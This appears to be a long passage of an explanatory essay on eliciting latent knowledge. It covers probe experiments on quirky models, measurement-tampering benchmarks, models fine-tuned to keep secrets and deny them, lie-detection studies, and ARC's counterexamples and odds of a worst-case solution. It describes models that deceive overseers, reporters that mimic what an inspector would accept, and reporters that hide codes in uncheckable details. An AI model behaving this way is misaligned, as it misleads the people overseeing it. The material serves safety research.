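The model's activations contained the right answers while it was answering as Bob. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's own prompts recovered 98% of the gap on questions it had not seen. This is better evidence than Farquhar and colleagues had for Chinchilla, because they scored logistic regression on its own training data. The evidence that the model uses this information is weaker. When Mallen and Belrose altered activations in the middle layers along a probe's direction, the effect on the output was fairly small. Directions found by logistic regression had less effect than those found by subtracting the average activation for false answers from the average for true ones.

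The layer also mattered. With the same training data, probes on middle layers usually kept reporting the truth when Bob's name appeared, but some probes on later layers switched to copying the model's output. Mallen and Belrose chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as on the best layer, when tested on the kind of question it had trained on. They proposed this rule partly because they had seen middle layers generalise better, so it may work less well on a model of a different kind.

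Contrast-consistent search and the principal component method did much worse when trained on all the questions, although the point of such methods is to learn from questions that nobody can label. Prompt wording also mattered. With the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B, contrast-consistent search recovered 67% with one standard prompt and nothing with a mixture of differently worded prompts, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

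Even the best method made many mistakes. An AUROC of 0.79 means it ranked about one in five pairs the wrong way. On hard subtraction questions it recovered 49% of the gap, which works out to an AUROC of about 0.63, compared with a ceiling of 0.90. Some of those errors could well be counterexamples in ARC's sense, since a probe on Alice's prompts found the answers much more reliably.

The experiment supports the claim that, in models of this size, simple probes can often report the right answer while the model outputs a wrong one, including on questions harder than any the probes learned from. It does not establish that such probes report what a model knows about questions no person can answer, because Mallen and Belrose needed questions with known answers. Their hard questions were additions with larger numbers and facts about smaller towns, and they warn against treating their measures of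 difficulty as a guide to what people find difficult.

In four of the datasets, the prompt asks whether Alice or Bob *thinks* that something is so, so the model's output for Bob is arguably a correct report of what he thinks. The experiment in which Alice gave her opinion of a text has the same weakness. The arithmetic datasets mostly avoid this problem because their prompts put a name after the sum but don't ask about the person's opinion.

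### Errors confined to what nobody can check

Mallen and Belrose point out a larger limitation in an appendix. They trained their probes on questions where the model was using a mechanism that tracks the truth. But a model might always use a mechanism that does not track the truth but gives wrong answers only on questions nobody can supervise. They did not test such a model.

Suppose the SmartVault's AI always outputs whatever answer an inspector would accept. When the inspector can see everything, that answer is true, so every labelled answer is correct. There is no Alice in this model, because its only reason for giving an answer is that the inspector would accept it. A probe trained on the labelled scenes may find a separate representation of where the diamond is, if there is one, but it may equally well find the representation of what the inspector would accept, which also matches every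 label.

A probe in the quirky experiments could not have learned Bob's rule this way. Alice's labels contradict the rule on many training questions, so a probe that followed it would have had a high loss. The experiments therefore test whether a probe copies the model's output, but not whether it copies a mistaken belief that fits all the labels. An experimenter could come closer to testing the latter by training a model to answer easy questions correctly and hard ones by Bob's rule, without any name in the prompt, and then training the probe on the easy ones. The experimenter would still have to know the answers to the hard ones.

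Mallen and Belrose also tried detecting untruthful answers instead of correcting them. They recorded the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged any question that produced an unusual pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.95. But Bob's name appeared in every untruthful example and in none of the reference examples, so the detector may have been reacting partly to an unfamiliar prompt.

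A larger study was less encouraging. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many kinds of detector. Some discriminated well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. Johnston et al. thought the technique might be useful in low-stakes settings but needed further advances before anyone relied on it in high-stakes ones.

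### Measurements that can be faked

An earlier benchmark, described in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), is closer to the SmartVault. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to predict several measurements that stand in for an outcome, as camera footage stands in for the diamond. The method under test then had to predict the outcome, using only training examples in which the measurements were accurate. A reporter that answers "yes" whenever the measurements look good fits all of those examples, but it is wrong when the measurements look good and the outcome is bad. Experimenters can count these errors because they have a record of the real outcome.

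This reproduces the tie between the two reporters better than the quirky models do, because the wrong reporter here reports whatever the sensors show. The weakness, according to Mallen and Belrose, is that nobody trained these models on the correct outcomes. If a reporter misses a case of tampering, the model may not have recognised it, in which case there was no knowledge of it to elicit.

A good score on the benchmark is evidence that a method can distinguish real outcomes from the kinds of tampering in the benchmark's datasets, but not that it would still do so once a system was searching for new ways to tamper. Roger and colleagues listed testing this among their future work, which would involve training a policy (a system that chooses actions) and measuring success more directly.

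### Secrets that a model uses but denies

A model that keeps a secret can have a second output that depends on the secret, whereas a model answering a trivia question has only its answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one model to give advice suited to a user of a particular gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. They trained another to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. A third followed an instruction encoded in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but would not reveal the instruction.

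Before trying to elicit the secrets, they checked that the models had them. The gender model answered two-option questions in which the right answer depended on the user's gender, but the question didn't reveal it. The model did about as well as an ordinary model that had the gender in its prompt. This is evidence that the model had the information, and it doesn't depend on what a probe finds.

The overseer was a smaller model that had to guess the secret from a single conversation and the elicitation method's output. For the encoded instructions, Cywiński and colleagues deliberately chose an overseer that could not decode them. The most successful methods needed no access to the model's internals. In one, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, they had the model write the user's side of the conversation,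 where its training to keep the secret might not apply. When the overseer asked directly, these methods revealed the gender and the encoded instructions more than 90% of the time.

They mostly failed on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning, which had strongly suppressed that one English word. Asking for the word in another language worked notably better. *The Elicitation Game* had also found that success depended on the task, in models that hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Prompting and changes to the activations recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models had to write code.

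Methods that read the model's internals also helped, though less. For example, the researchers converted the activations of a middle layer into the words they most resembled and showed these to the overseer. The same procedure gave almost no benefit when applied to the original model, before it had learned any secret, so the information came from the planted secret. One reason for the smaller gains is that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret may be missing from the activations at that moment.

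In an earlier draft, these methods had done much better on the secret word. The models had been trained on little besides the secret, which biased their activations towards it whatever the conversation was about. When Cywiński and colleagues mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data, the advantage disappeared. A successful test relies on background assumptions just as a failed one does, and this one relied on the false assumption that the secret looked like ordinary knowledge.

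Cywiński and colleagues have good evidence that a model can use information it denies having, and that an overseer weaker than the model can sometimes extract that information with little effort. They do not claim the same for a model that keeps its secrets more robustly. Each of their models learned its secret in a single round of fine-tuning, and they expect that secrets that arise in ordinary training may be spread more widely through the network and harder to find.

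### Honesty without labels for the task

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) restricted the method instead of the overseer. A technique could use unrelated data, such as ordinary true and false statements, but no labels or demonstrations that required understanding the test. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, tested its Claude models in five settings. In two, a released model gave false answers under pressure from the prompt. The other three used models fine-tuned to conceal something.

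One of these models obeyed encrypted instructions but denied knowing of any. It might receive "treat each moment like high drama" with every letter shifted 19 places along the alphabet. An overseer without the key cannot tell whether the denial is true, but the experimenters can, because they wrote the instruction.

The most successful technique was fine-tuning on examples of honest answers to prompts that encouraged deception. It raised the average rate of honest responses from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. Any further training might have reduced the models' ability to lie, so the researchers also fine-tuned them on computer code and ordinary text. That training had clearly smaller effects.

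Lie detection was harder to improve. Asking a model whether its earlier statement was false gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and asking the version trained for honesty gave 0.88. Linear probes for truth did so poorly in early trials that the researchers stopped working on them.

Linear probes did well on the quirky models, but Mallen and Belrose trained them on easier questions from the same dataset, whereas Wang and colleagues allowed only data from unrelated tasks. An overseer who can label some questions of the right kind is therefore in a much better position than one who cannot. Wang and colleagues also found a feature in a smaller Claude model that represented a correct multiple-choice answer and detected every lie in one of the settings, but choosing that feature required understanding what the setting was about.

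The results show that general training in honesty can carry over to matters the trainers gave no guidance on. They do not show whether it would carry over to a model that lies consistently. These models had learned to lie in particular contexts but not to defend the lies elsewhere, which may be why asking them worked so well. The researchers had not tried hard to build models that would defend their lies. Honesty also improved least in the setting closest to an audit, a model with a hidden objective, where training achieved 36% and prompting alone 10%.

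### Whether the model was lying at all

All these experiments need correct labels for what the model knew as well as for what was true. Wang and colleagues doubted some of their labels. One of their models imitated a weaker model's mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. Its wrong solutions might have been lies, or it might have been confused or had no settled belief. As a check, they had the model write the user's next message. In these messages, it called its wrong solutions wrong 77% of the time, but it also called about 40% of the correct ones wrong.

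Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this problem is general. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. This is narrower than failing to report latent knowledge, which a model may do without intending to deceive. But most of the difficulties they describe also apply to the simpler question of whether a model believes that what it says is false.

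A model may give a false answer by reflex. For example, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may have learned only a response to the name. A model may also give a false answer because it is playing a role. In one common test, researchers tell the model that it is a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, with reason to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture, which suggests that it was writing fiction.

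Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. But Gemini almost always stopped playing a role, such as the White House guard, when they told it to. An experimenter who compared Gemini's answers with and without the prompt would label both the claim to be Qwen and the guard's statements as lies, although Gemini may have believed it was Qwen.

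Planting a belief by fine-tuning does not avoid the problem, because experimenters still have to find out whether the model has acquired it. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they lose the most obvious way to check. Smith and colleagues see some promise in beliefs, such as those about the user's gender, that affect the model's behaviour beyond what it says about them.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, followed this approach at the UK's AI Security Institute. They examined seven existing families of models that researchers had trained to lie, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One of them reasons that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates her account of a trip to the bakery into French. When she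 asks whether it thinks she is male or female, it writes in its reasoning that it knows and should deny it, and then denies knowing.

They tested four detectors and scored each by averaging its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. Three of the detectors used the model's activations or the probabilities of its outputs. When a prompt told an ordinary model to lie, these three scored 0.81 to 0.85. On the 13 trained models, the two from earlier work fell to 0.50 and 0.52, and a new probe, which reads the activations after someone asks the model whether it lied, scored 0.65. The fourth detector, another model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82. Someone who had tested the first three only on prompted lies would have badly overestimated how well they detect lies learned in training.

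The test that produced the score of 0.82 favours a detector that reads the model's written reasoning, because Cooney and colleagues accepted a model only if its hidden belief showed in that reasoning. They describe the difficulty as circular. Nobody can show that a model holds a belief it denies without detecting the lie, so a test can include only lies that somebody can detect in at least one setting. The result is evidence that reading the reasoning works when the belief appears there, but it provides little evidence about a model whose reasoning does not mention the belief.

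Some researchers look for falsehoods that no experimenter planted. Marks and Nanda (2026) studied Qwen3 models, whose Chinese developers trained them to censor sensitive subjects. These models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong but occasionally answer correctly, which indicates that they have the information. Using these models avoids the artefacts of a planted secret, but experimenters can still use only subjects on which they know the facts. Tests for lies also miss some failures to report, because a model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false, as Anthropic noted in 2026.

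### Waiting for a proof

In every experiment so far, the experimenter knew the answers when the reporter gave them, so a reporter could have passed by answering as a well-informed person would. Delayed verification, in which somebody finds the answers only later, removes this possibility. The following proposal, which has not been carried out in any of the work described here, uses mathematical claims that specialists cannot yet judge.

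1. The experimenter collects several hundred such claims and writes each one in the language of a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof.
2. He trains the reporter on claims that people can judge, then records its answer to each open claim. He also records what most specialists guess.
3. He waits until a person or a machine finds a proof of a claim, or of its negation, that the proof assistant accepts.
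4. He scores the reporter separately on the claims that the specialists got wrong.

The last step distinguishes the two reporters. If the specialists turn out to be wrong about 40 of 400 settled claims, a human simulator that reproduces their guesses gets all 40 wrong, while a direct translator gets those 40 right wherever the predictor knows the answer. If a reporter gets all 40 right, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on claims of this kind is below about 7%.

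A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, because the predictor may not know whether the claim is true. The experimenter could give the predictor a second task that depends on the claim, such as predicting the result of a long computer search for a counterexample to the conjecture. If the predictor gets many such results right where the specialists would not, it probably knows something they don't. The experimenter would also have to balance true claims against false ones, since mathematicians tend to write down conjectures they expect to be true. He would also have to check that the formal version means the same as the question he put to the reporter.

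Success would extend the evidence to questions that no person could answer when the reporter answered them. But the claims that people settle within a few years are not a random sample of those open now, and some may never be settled. A proof assistant is also much harder to fool than a person sent to inspect the SmartVault.

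## From the failure of one method to the solvability of the problem

Contrast-consistent search and all the methods that Christiano and colleagues proposed in their report fail the worst-case standard. These failures don't show that ELK has no worst-case solution. A method works if it succeeds in every plausible case, and the problem is solvable if at least one feasible method does so. A counterexample to one method therefore rules out only that method.

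### Two claims and their negations

The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let *S*(*m*, *c*) mean that method *m* succeeds in case *c*, i.e. that it produces a reporter that never gives a plainly wrong answer that contradicts the predictor's latent knowledge. The variable *m* can be any feasible method, and *c* any plausible case. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one", and ¬ means "not".

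| Claim | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Method *m* works | ∀*c* *S*(*m*, *c*) | *m* succeeds in every case |
| Method *m* does not work | ∃*c* ¬*S*(*m*, *c*) | *m* fails in at least one case |
| The problem is solvable | ∃*m* ∀*c* *S*(*m*, *c*) | Some method succeeds in every case |
| The problem is unsolvable | ∀*m* ∃*c* ¬*S*(*m*, *c*) | Every method fails in at least one case |

Showing that the problem is unsolvable would require a counterexample to every practical method. Counterexamples to ten methods don't settle whether an eleventh has one. There are far too many possible training procedures to check individually, and in *Prizes for ELK proposals* ARC estimated that it had explored only a small fraction of the possible strategies.

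Linear programming means maximising a quantity under linear constraints. The simplex method usually solves these problems quickly, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which a standard version of it takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Seven years later, Leonid Khachiyan proved that a different method, the ellipsoid method, never needs more than polynomial time. Klee and Minty's counterexamples were still valid, but they applied only to the simplex method. People kept using the simplex method because it was usually faster in practice.

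The order of the quantifiers matters too. Suppose there were only three affordable methods and three plausible cases.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Method B | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Method C | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

If these three were the only affordable methods, the problem would be unsolvable, because each fails in at least one case. At least two methods succeed in each case, so someone who knew which case he was in could choose one that works, but the owner of the SmartVault doesn't know how his predictor reasons. If a fourth affordable method succeeded in all three cases, the problem would turn out to be solvable, even though every existing entry in the table would stay the same.

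A solution therefore requires more than the existence of a good reporter in each case. Christiano and colleagues can describe a direct translator for a predictor that works by inference in a Bayes net, but they lack a single training procedure that would find the direct translator whatever the predictor was like.

A commenter on *My research methodology* pointed out that the builder-breaker game resembles a technique computer scientists use to synthesise programs. The commenter described the technique as a loop, which for ELK would run as follows.

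1. Choose a method and start an empty list of cases.
2. Look for a case in which the method fails. If there is none, the method works.
3. Otherwise, add that case to the list, look for a method that succeeds in every case on the list, and go back to step 2.

Each step deals with only one difficult quantifier, since the list of cases in step 3 is short. The loop can also end in step 3. If no practical method succeeds in every case on the list, that short list is enough to show that the problem is unsolvable. The three cases in the table would be such a list. In practice, people can only report that they haven't found a suitable method yet, which is much weaker than showing that none exists.

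### What would show that every method fails

A proof of unsolvability often contains a recipe for constructing, from any proposed method, a case where that method fails. Number theory has a simple example. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, but at *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The formula *n*² − 79*n* + 1,601 gives primes for *n* from 0 to 79, but at *n* = 80 it also gives 1,681. Finding such failures one at a time would never settle whether some other polynomial gives only primes, but a short argument rules out all polynomials except constants such as 7.

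1. Take any non-constant polynomial *f* with whole-number coefficients. If *f*(0) is not prime, it has already failed. Otherwise, call this prime *p*.
2. If *n* is a multiple of *p*, then every term of *f*(*n*) is a multiple of *p*, so *f*(*n*) is too.
3. The only prime that is a multiple of *p* is *p* itself, and a non-constant polynomial takes the value *p* only finitely many times.
4. Therefore *f*(*n*) is not prime for some multiple *n* of *p*.

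For Euler's formula, *p* is 41 and *f*(41) is 41 × 43. The recipe also works on polynomials that nobody has written down, which no list of failed formulas could cover.

Some readers of *My research methodology* sketched similar general arguments about alignment. One described a story that seems to fit any algorithm. The designers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works in every circumstance they considered, and the rule fails when the overlooked one arises. Christiano replied that he would also start from this story, but would then ask what rule the model learned and why it leads to disaster, and that the story sometimes turns out to be implausible. Unlike the recipe for polynomials, which always produces a particular number, this story gives only an outline, and someone would have to fill in the details separately for each method.

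Another commenter, Ofer, considered all schemes in which developers train helper models to make or check a more powerful one. Suppose every model capable enough to help is also too capable for people to check without further helpers. Then at some point the developers will have to train a helper that may itself be dangerous. Ofer compared this with evolution, which may never have produced a creature that was both as useful as a human and as simple as the first mammal. If the supposition is true, the argument applies to the whole class of schemes, but Ofer did not show that it is true. The argument also would not apply to methods that need no helpers.

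Complexity theory has a more rigorous way to argue about all methods at once, which is to prove a lower bound on the resources any method needs. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* applies this to alignment. In its model, agents communicate about a set of objectives until they probably agree approximately on all of them, and the lower bounds hold whatever method the agents use. Such a bound could be relevant to ELK because solvability requires a method that doesn't use too many resources. But ELK is about getting true answers out of one predictor, so to transfer the bound, somebody would have to show that any solution to ELK could also be used to reach such an agreement with few additional resources.

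In 2021, the researchers at ARC did not think they were close to an impossibility result. Christiano and colleagues had initially expected it to be hard to find any loss function that favours the direct translator over the human simulator, but several of their techniques then seemed to handle the simplest version of that difficulty. They were no longer sure that there was a fundamental obstacle, rather than many technical problems with particular approaches. If there was one, they thought nobody had yet found a counterexample that cleanly captured it, and that finding one would be major progress. Christiano describes such a result as a second way for his research to succeed, because it would show what assumptions about the world a working method needs.

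### Whether solvability is an empirical question

No measurement could show that some polynomial gives only primes after all. Christiano suspects that whether alignment is solvable may be a similar question. In the comments on *My research methodology*, he discussed egregious misalignment, his term for AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He wrote that this failure seems preventable and that his intuition about it does not seem to depend on empirical facts, so it seemed plausible to him that the solubility of the problem "also isn't empirically contingent". Another commenter asked whether he meant that no laws of physics would allow a world in which people like us built a very capable AI and had no way to avoid this outcome.

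He is probably right about ELK if somebody first specifies the problem completely. A training procedure is an algorithm, so its output for a given network, dataset and sequence of random numbers is a mathematical fact. If we also fix which cases count as plausible, what resources a method may use and what counts as a plainly wrong answer, then whether any method meets the standard depends only on logic and mathematics, even if nobody can work out the answer.

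However, empirical facts affect which version of the problem is worth solving. A fact about physics or about how overseers behave might make a case implausible. Researchers would also have to measure how much more expensive a safe method is. Christiano expects that they may be able to show on paper that the factor is bounded, but it matters a great deal whether it is 1.01 or 101. An experiment that rules out cases or lowers the estimated cost might therefore show that the version of ELK that matters to developers is solvable, but it would not change the answer for the original version.

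Several commenters doubted that anyone should expect a worst-case solution. One found egregious misalignment entirely natural, perhaps because many goals give an AI the same reasons to seek power. Another objected to calling it a strange failure, arguing that it is the default result of optimising for almost anything and that nobody can yet write code that avoids it. Christiano answered with his comparison to insecure software, which is also the default but, in his view, avoidable.

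The problem may be solvable even if the critics are right. Almost all the programs someone could write fail to sort a list of numbers, yet some sort every list. But people know this because they have such programs and can prove that they work. Alignment has no comparable example, so Christiano's belief that the failure is preventable rests mostly on intuition, which the critics don't share.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had worked in cryptography, said that the comparison with that field had made him much more pessimistic, and asked why it had not done the same to Christiano. Christiano replied that theorists can usually think of possible attacks on practical systems, and that these systems fail mostly because people give security a low priority. He added that he might become more pessimistic if he went through concrete cases in which experts' analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising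 ways. Such cases would be historical evidence about how far to trust arguments on paper, so they could reasonably change his estimate of whether a solution exists, even if its existence is a mathematical fact.

### Experiments and numerical evidence

Someone can be uncertain about a question whose answer could not have been different. Before anyone calculates a distant digit of π, it is reasonable to give each possible digit a probability of 10%. Mathematicians also use calculations to judge conjectures they cannot prove. For example, Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, and most mathematicians believe the conjecture.

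A conjecture can be false even when a great deal of such evidence supports it. In 1919, George Pólya conjectured that for every *n* from 2 upwards, at least half of the whole numbers up to *n* have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately. This is true for every *n* up to 900 million, but it fails at 906,150,257.

Testing a single ELK method resembles checking Goldbach's conjecture for particular numbers, because each test covers one instance of a claim about all cases. The tests are less conclusive than the calculations, since an experimenter also has to judge what the model knew. They provide even less evidence about whether ELK is solvable, which depends on all possible methods as well as all cases. Finding that one method fails is like finding that Euler's formula n² + n + 41 doesn't give a prime at n = 40, before anyone has proved that no non-constant polynomial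 with integer coefficients gives only primes.

P versus NP is a closer comparison. The question is whether some algorithm solves every instance of certain problems in polynomial time. Like ELK, it is about whether some method can handle every case with limited resources. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, partly because so many attempts have failed and partly because those attempts were fairly varied. Thousands of these problems are equivalent, because a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for all. People working on scheduling, logic and graphs, often with no interest in P versus NP, would therefore have solved it if they had found a fast algorithm for their own problem.

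In *My research methodology*, Christiano accepts that worst-case alignment could be as hard as P versus NP. He thinks problems that hard are surprisingly rare, and that in mathematics and theoretical computer science people often either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't. Even P versus NP has brought what he calls consolation prizes, such as results about why its difficulty is so hard to prove.

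### From 50% to 48.7%

Christiano and his colleagues disagreed about whether ELK is solvable in the worst case, and the 50% estimate was Christiano's alone. He also gave a 25% chance that major progress within a year would change their picture. Both estimates date from December 2021. ARC has since turned to finding mechanistic explanations of how networks behave and using them to detect and address misalignment. *Returning to ARC* describes this plan as an ambitious bet.

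*My research methodology* gives a 25–50% chance that researchers can find an alignment strategy for which they cannot think of a plausible failure. This differs slightly from the chance that the problem is solvable, because researchers might never find a solution that exists, or might overlook a flaw in a strategy that seems to work.

Christiano calls his reasons "a soup of optimistic intuitions" and thinks it would be crazy to base confidence on them. Besides the record of theoretical problems, he mentions that the task seemed much less hopeless to him than it had ten years earlier. He also points out that modern machine learning relies largely on simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at scale, so alignment might rely on such algorithms too. But he considers the imprecise statement of the problem a big reason for extra scepticism, since mathematicians usually know exactly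 what they are trying to prove.

Bayes's theorem shows how far a failed method should move someone who starts at 50%. Every likelihood in the rest of this section is an assumption chosen for illustration, since nobody has a way to measure them. Suppose researchers study a new method and find a counterexample. If ELK is unsolvable, every method has a counterexample, so we can give this result a probability of 1, assuming that the researchers are good enough to find it. If ELK is solvable, most methods still fail, so we can give it 0.95. The new probability that ELK is solvable is

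(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.475 / 0.975 ≈ 48.7%.

The failure barely changes the estimate because it was likely whether or not ELK is solvable. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the failure if ELK is solvable divided by its probability if ELK isn't, is 0.95. For ten independent failures, the ratios multiply to 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, and the probability that ELK is solvable falls from 50% to 0.60/1.60, or about 37%.

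Even 0.95 may exaggerate the effect, because it gives each new method a 5% chance of working if a solution exists. For a method that nobody expected to work, 0.999 might be more reasonable. Ten independent failures would then reduce the probability that a solution exists only from 50% to 49.7%.

### Why 197 proposals were not 197 independent failures

If we treated all 197 proposals in ARC's contest as independent failures, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.95, the probability that ELK is solvable would fall from 50% to 0.004%. This absurd result comes from unrealistic assumptions. A likelihood ratio of 0.95 means that each proposal would have a 5% chance of succeeding if ELK were solvable, so a contest lasting about two months should have produced about ten complete solutions. Treating the failures as independent also counts each one as new information, although many proposals failed for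 the same reason.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* grouped about 90% of the entries into families by the counterexamples they failed on. ARC had already considered most of the approaches and had underestimated how much the entries would converge.

Some entrants wanted to exploit the fact that only the direct translator changes its answer when the diamond is gone but the footage is the same. They proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers are harder to predict, or whose answers change more when the predictor's internal state changes. ARC's counterexample defeats both versions. The reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after seeing the footage, then answers as if it were real. Its answers vary a lot but have nothing to do with where the diamond is.

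The largest group of prizewinners required the answers to be useful to a second AI, for example in guessing the predictor's activations. Random answers might not help with such a task. But a reporter could encode useful information for the second AI in its choice of words, or in false answers to questions that people can't check. Some entrants tried to prevent this by restricting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent. ARC then described a reporter that hides the code in details that the observations leave open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon or whether somebody has tampered with the camera.

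Sam Marks proposed penalising abrupt changes in the answers. In one example, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond still in place. He takes one second to raise it on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. A human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that all is well, whereas a direct translator gives nearly the same answer throughout. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores what it knows as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence changes the predictor's internal state only slightly but reverses the sentence's meaning, so the direct translator's answers also change abruptly.

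These three counterexamples look quite different, but others share an assumption. In at least five of the families, ARC's objection relies on a case in which some form of human simulation is simpler than direct translation, and often faster too. For instance, a reporter that answers at random is easier for training to find than a direct translator only if simulating a person is easy. If somebody showed that direct translation is simpler and faster in every plausible case, all these objections would fail.

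When failures share a cause, those after the first add little evidence about whether ELK is solvable. Suppose we know that one method fails because human simulation is easier than direct translation, and we then learn that a second method fails for the same reason. Given the first failure, the second was almost certain whether or not ELK is solvable. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the probability that ELK is solvable stays at about 48.7%. The table shows how this probability changes with the number of failures we treat as independent, again with a ratio of 0.95 for each.

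| How to count the failures | Independent failures | Probability that ELK is solvable |
|---|---|---|
| All have the same cause | 1 | 48.7% |
| One for each prizewinning family | 6 | 42.4% |
| One for each proposal | 197 | 0.004% |

Counting the families is more reasonable than counting the proposals, but six may still be too many. Several families have the same difficulty, and the entrants had all read the same report, which probably led them to look for similar methods. The failures of their proposals are much better evidence about the kinds of method in that report than about methods nobody had thought of.

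The counterexamples also differ in strength. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) said that the reporter that hides a code in open details requires a substantive additional pessimistic assumption. For proposals that compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, ARC was not sure that the bad reporter could run in a reasonable time. If a counterexample might be impossible, the method has not definitely failed, and the likelihood ratio should be even closer to 1.

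Experimental failures can share a cause as well. Most of the methods that Anthropic reported on in 2026 tended to pick up the most salient feature in the data. If another method with this weakness failed, we would learn little about whether ELK is solvable.

### A success that is nearly as likely either way

Successful tests also move the estimate only a little. Suppose a probe finds the right answers on questions harder than those it learned from, as the probes on quirky models often did. If ELK is solvable, we might give this result a probability of 0.6. If ELK is unsolvable, the method has a counterexample somewhere, but it may be in a case that nobody tested, so the result could still have a probability of 0.5. Starting from 50%, the new probability is

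(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.55 ≈ 54.5%.

Under the same assumptions, the probe does badly with probability 0.4 if ELK is solvable and 0.5 if it isn't, so a bad result would lower the estimate to 44.4%. Anyone who would treat a success as encouraging must therefore treat a failure on the same test as discouraging. This drop is larger than the one to 48.7% because a counterexample somewhere is nearly certain for any new method, whereas doing badly on this particular test is not.

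People who disagree about the value of experiments may really disagree about how large the gap between 0.6 and 0.5 should be. Someone who expects the same obstacles in today's models and in the worst case might widen it. Someone who thinks today's models provide almost no evidence about the hardest cases might choose 0.51 and 0.5, and the same success would then raise his estimate only to 50.5%.

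Successes are no more independent than failures. If the likelihood of a success is 0.6 when ELK is solvable and 0.5 when it isn't, ten independent successes would raise the probability that ELK is solvable from 50% to 86%. But successes on ten datasets of simple factual questions might all have the same cause, such as models of a certain size representing the truth of such statements in a form that a linear probe can read. After the first few datasets, another success would then be likely even if ELK were unsolvable. A success on a question that the overseer could not have answered would be more informative, because a human simulator would probably have got it wrong.

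## Findings that could change the odds of a worst-case solution

ARC's counterexamples rest partly on premises about things that researchers can measure. For example, several assume that honest translation takes more computation as predictors grow, while simulating a person does not. Measuring how much computation each takes could therefore be more informative about whether ELK has a worst-case solution than finding another probe that does well on factual questions.

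Even if honest translation took little computation in every network researchers examined, a breaker could still describe a network in which it took a lot. The finding would bear on the worst case only if it came with a reason why no plausible network could be like that, or with a practical way to train predictors so that translation still takes little computation. A negative finding applies to the worst case more easily, because a single trained network with the property the breaker assumed shows that the case is plausible.

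### Whether translation costs more than simulation

The builder can try to break the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss on the labels + *w* × penalty

The number *w* sets how much the penalty counts. If the labels are correct, the first term is the same for both reporters, so training should favour the one with the lower penalty.

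Christiano and colleagues start with a penalty on complexity. The human simulator must contain a person's whole model of the world and a procedure for drawing inferences from it. The direct translator only needs a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's model. The builder could widen this gap in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator would then need rules for only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need the whole human model.

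The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger, which makes the translator more complex but not the simulator, as in the Game of Life example. Suppose the predictor represents the world in terms of low-level physics, and the question is how many people are in the room. The translator's rule gets longer as the predictor moves from rigid bodies to molecules, then to atoms, then to fields, with no obvious limit even for this one question. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is not very realistic and that nobody could extend it forever, since the physical world has finite complexity.

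A penalty on computing time does somewhat better, because the simulator has to run a person's inference for every question, whereas the translator can look the answer up. The translator's advantage might grow with the size of the predictor, since it can reuse inference the predictor has already done, although even a lookup could be slow in a predictor with 10¹³ nodes. The breaker has to argue that the training questions are too easy for this advantage to matter. Harder questions may not help, because neither reporter could answer some of them. For example, if the scene contains an encrypted message that neither the simulator nor the predictor can decipher, the translator has nothing to look up. Christiano and colleagues find the breaker's counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones, and they leave open whether a clever dataset could make translation the faster option.

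"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. Suppose the predictor works through events in order and produces the footage last. A thief takes the diamond and puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips an hour after he leaves. The translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the screen rips.

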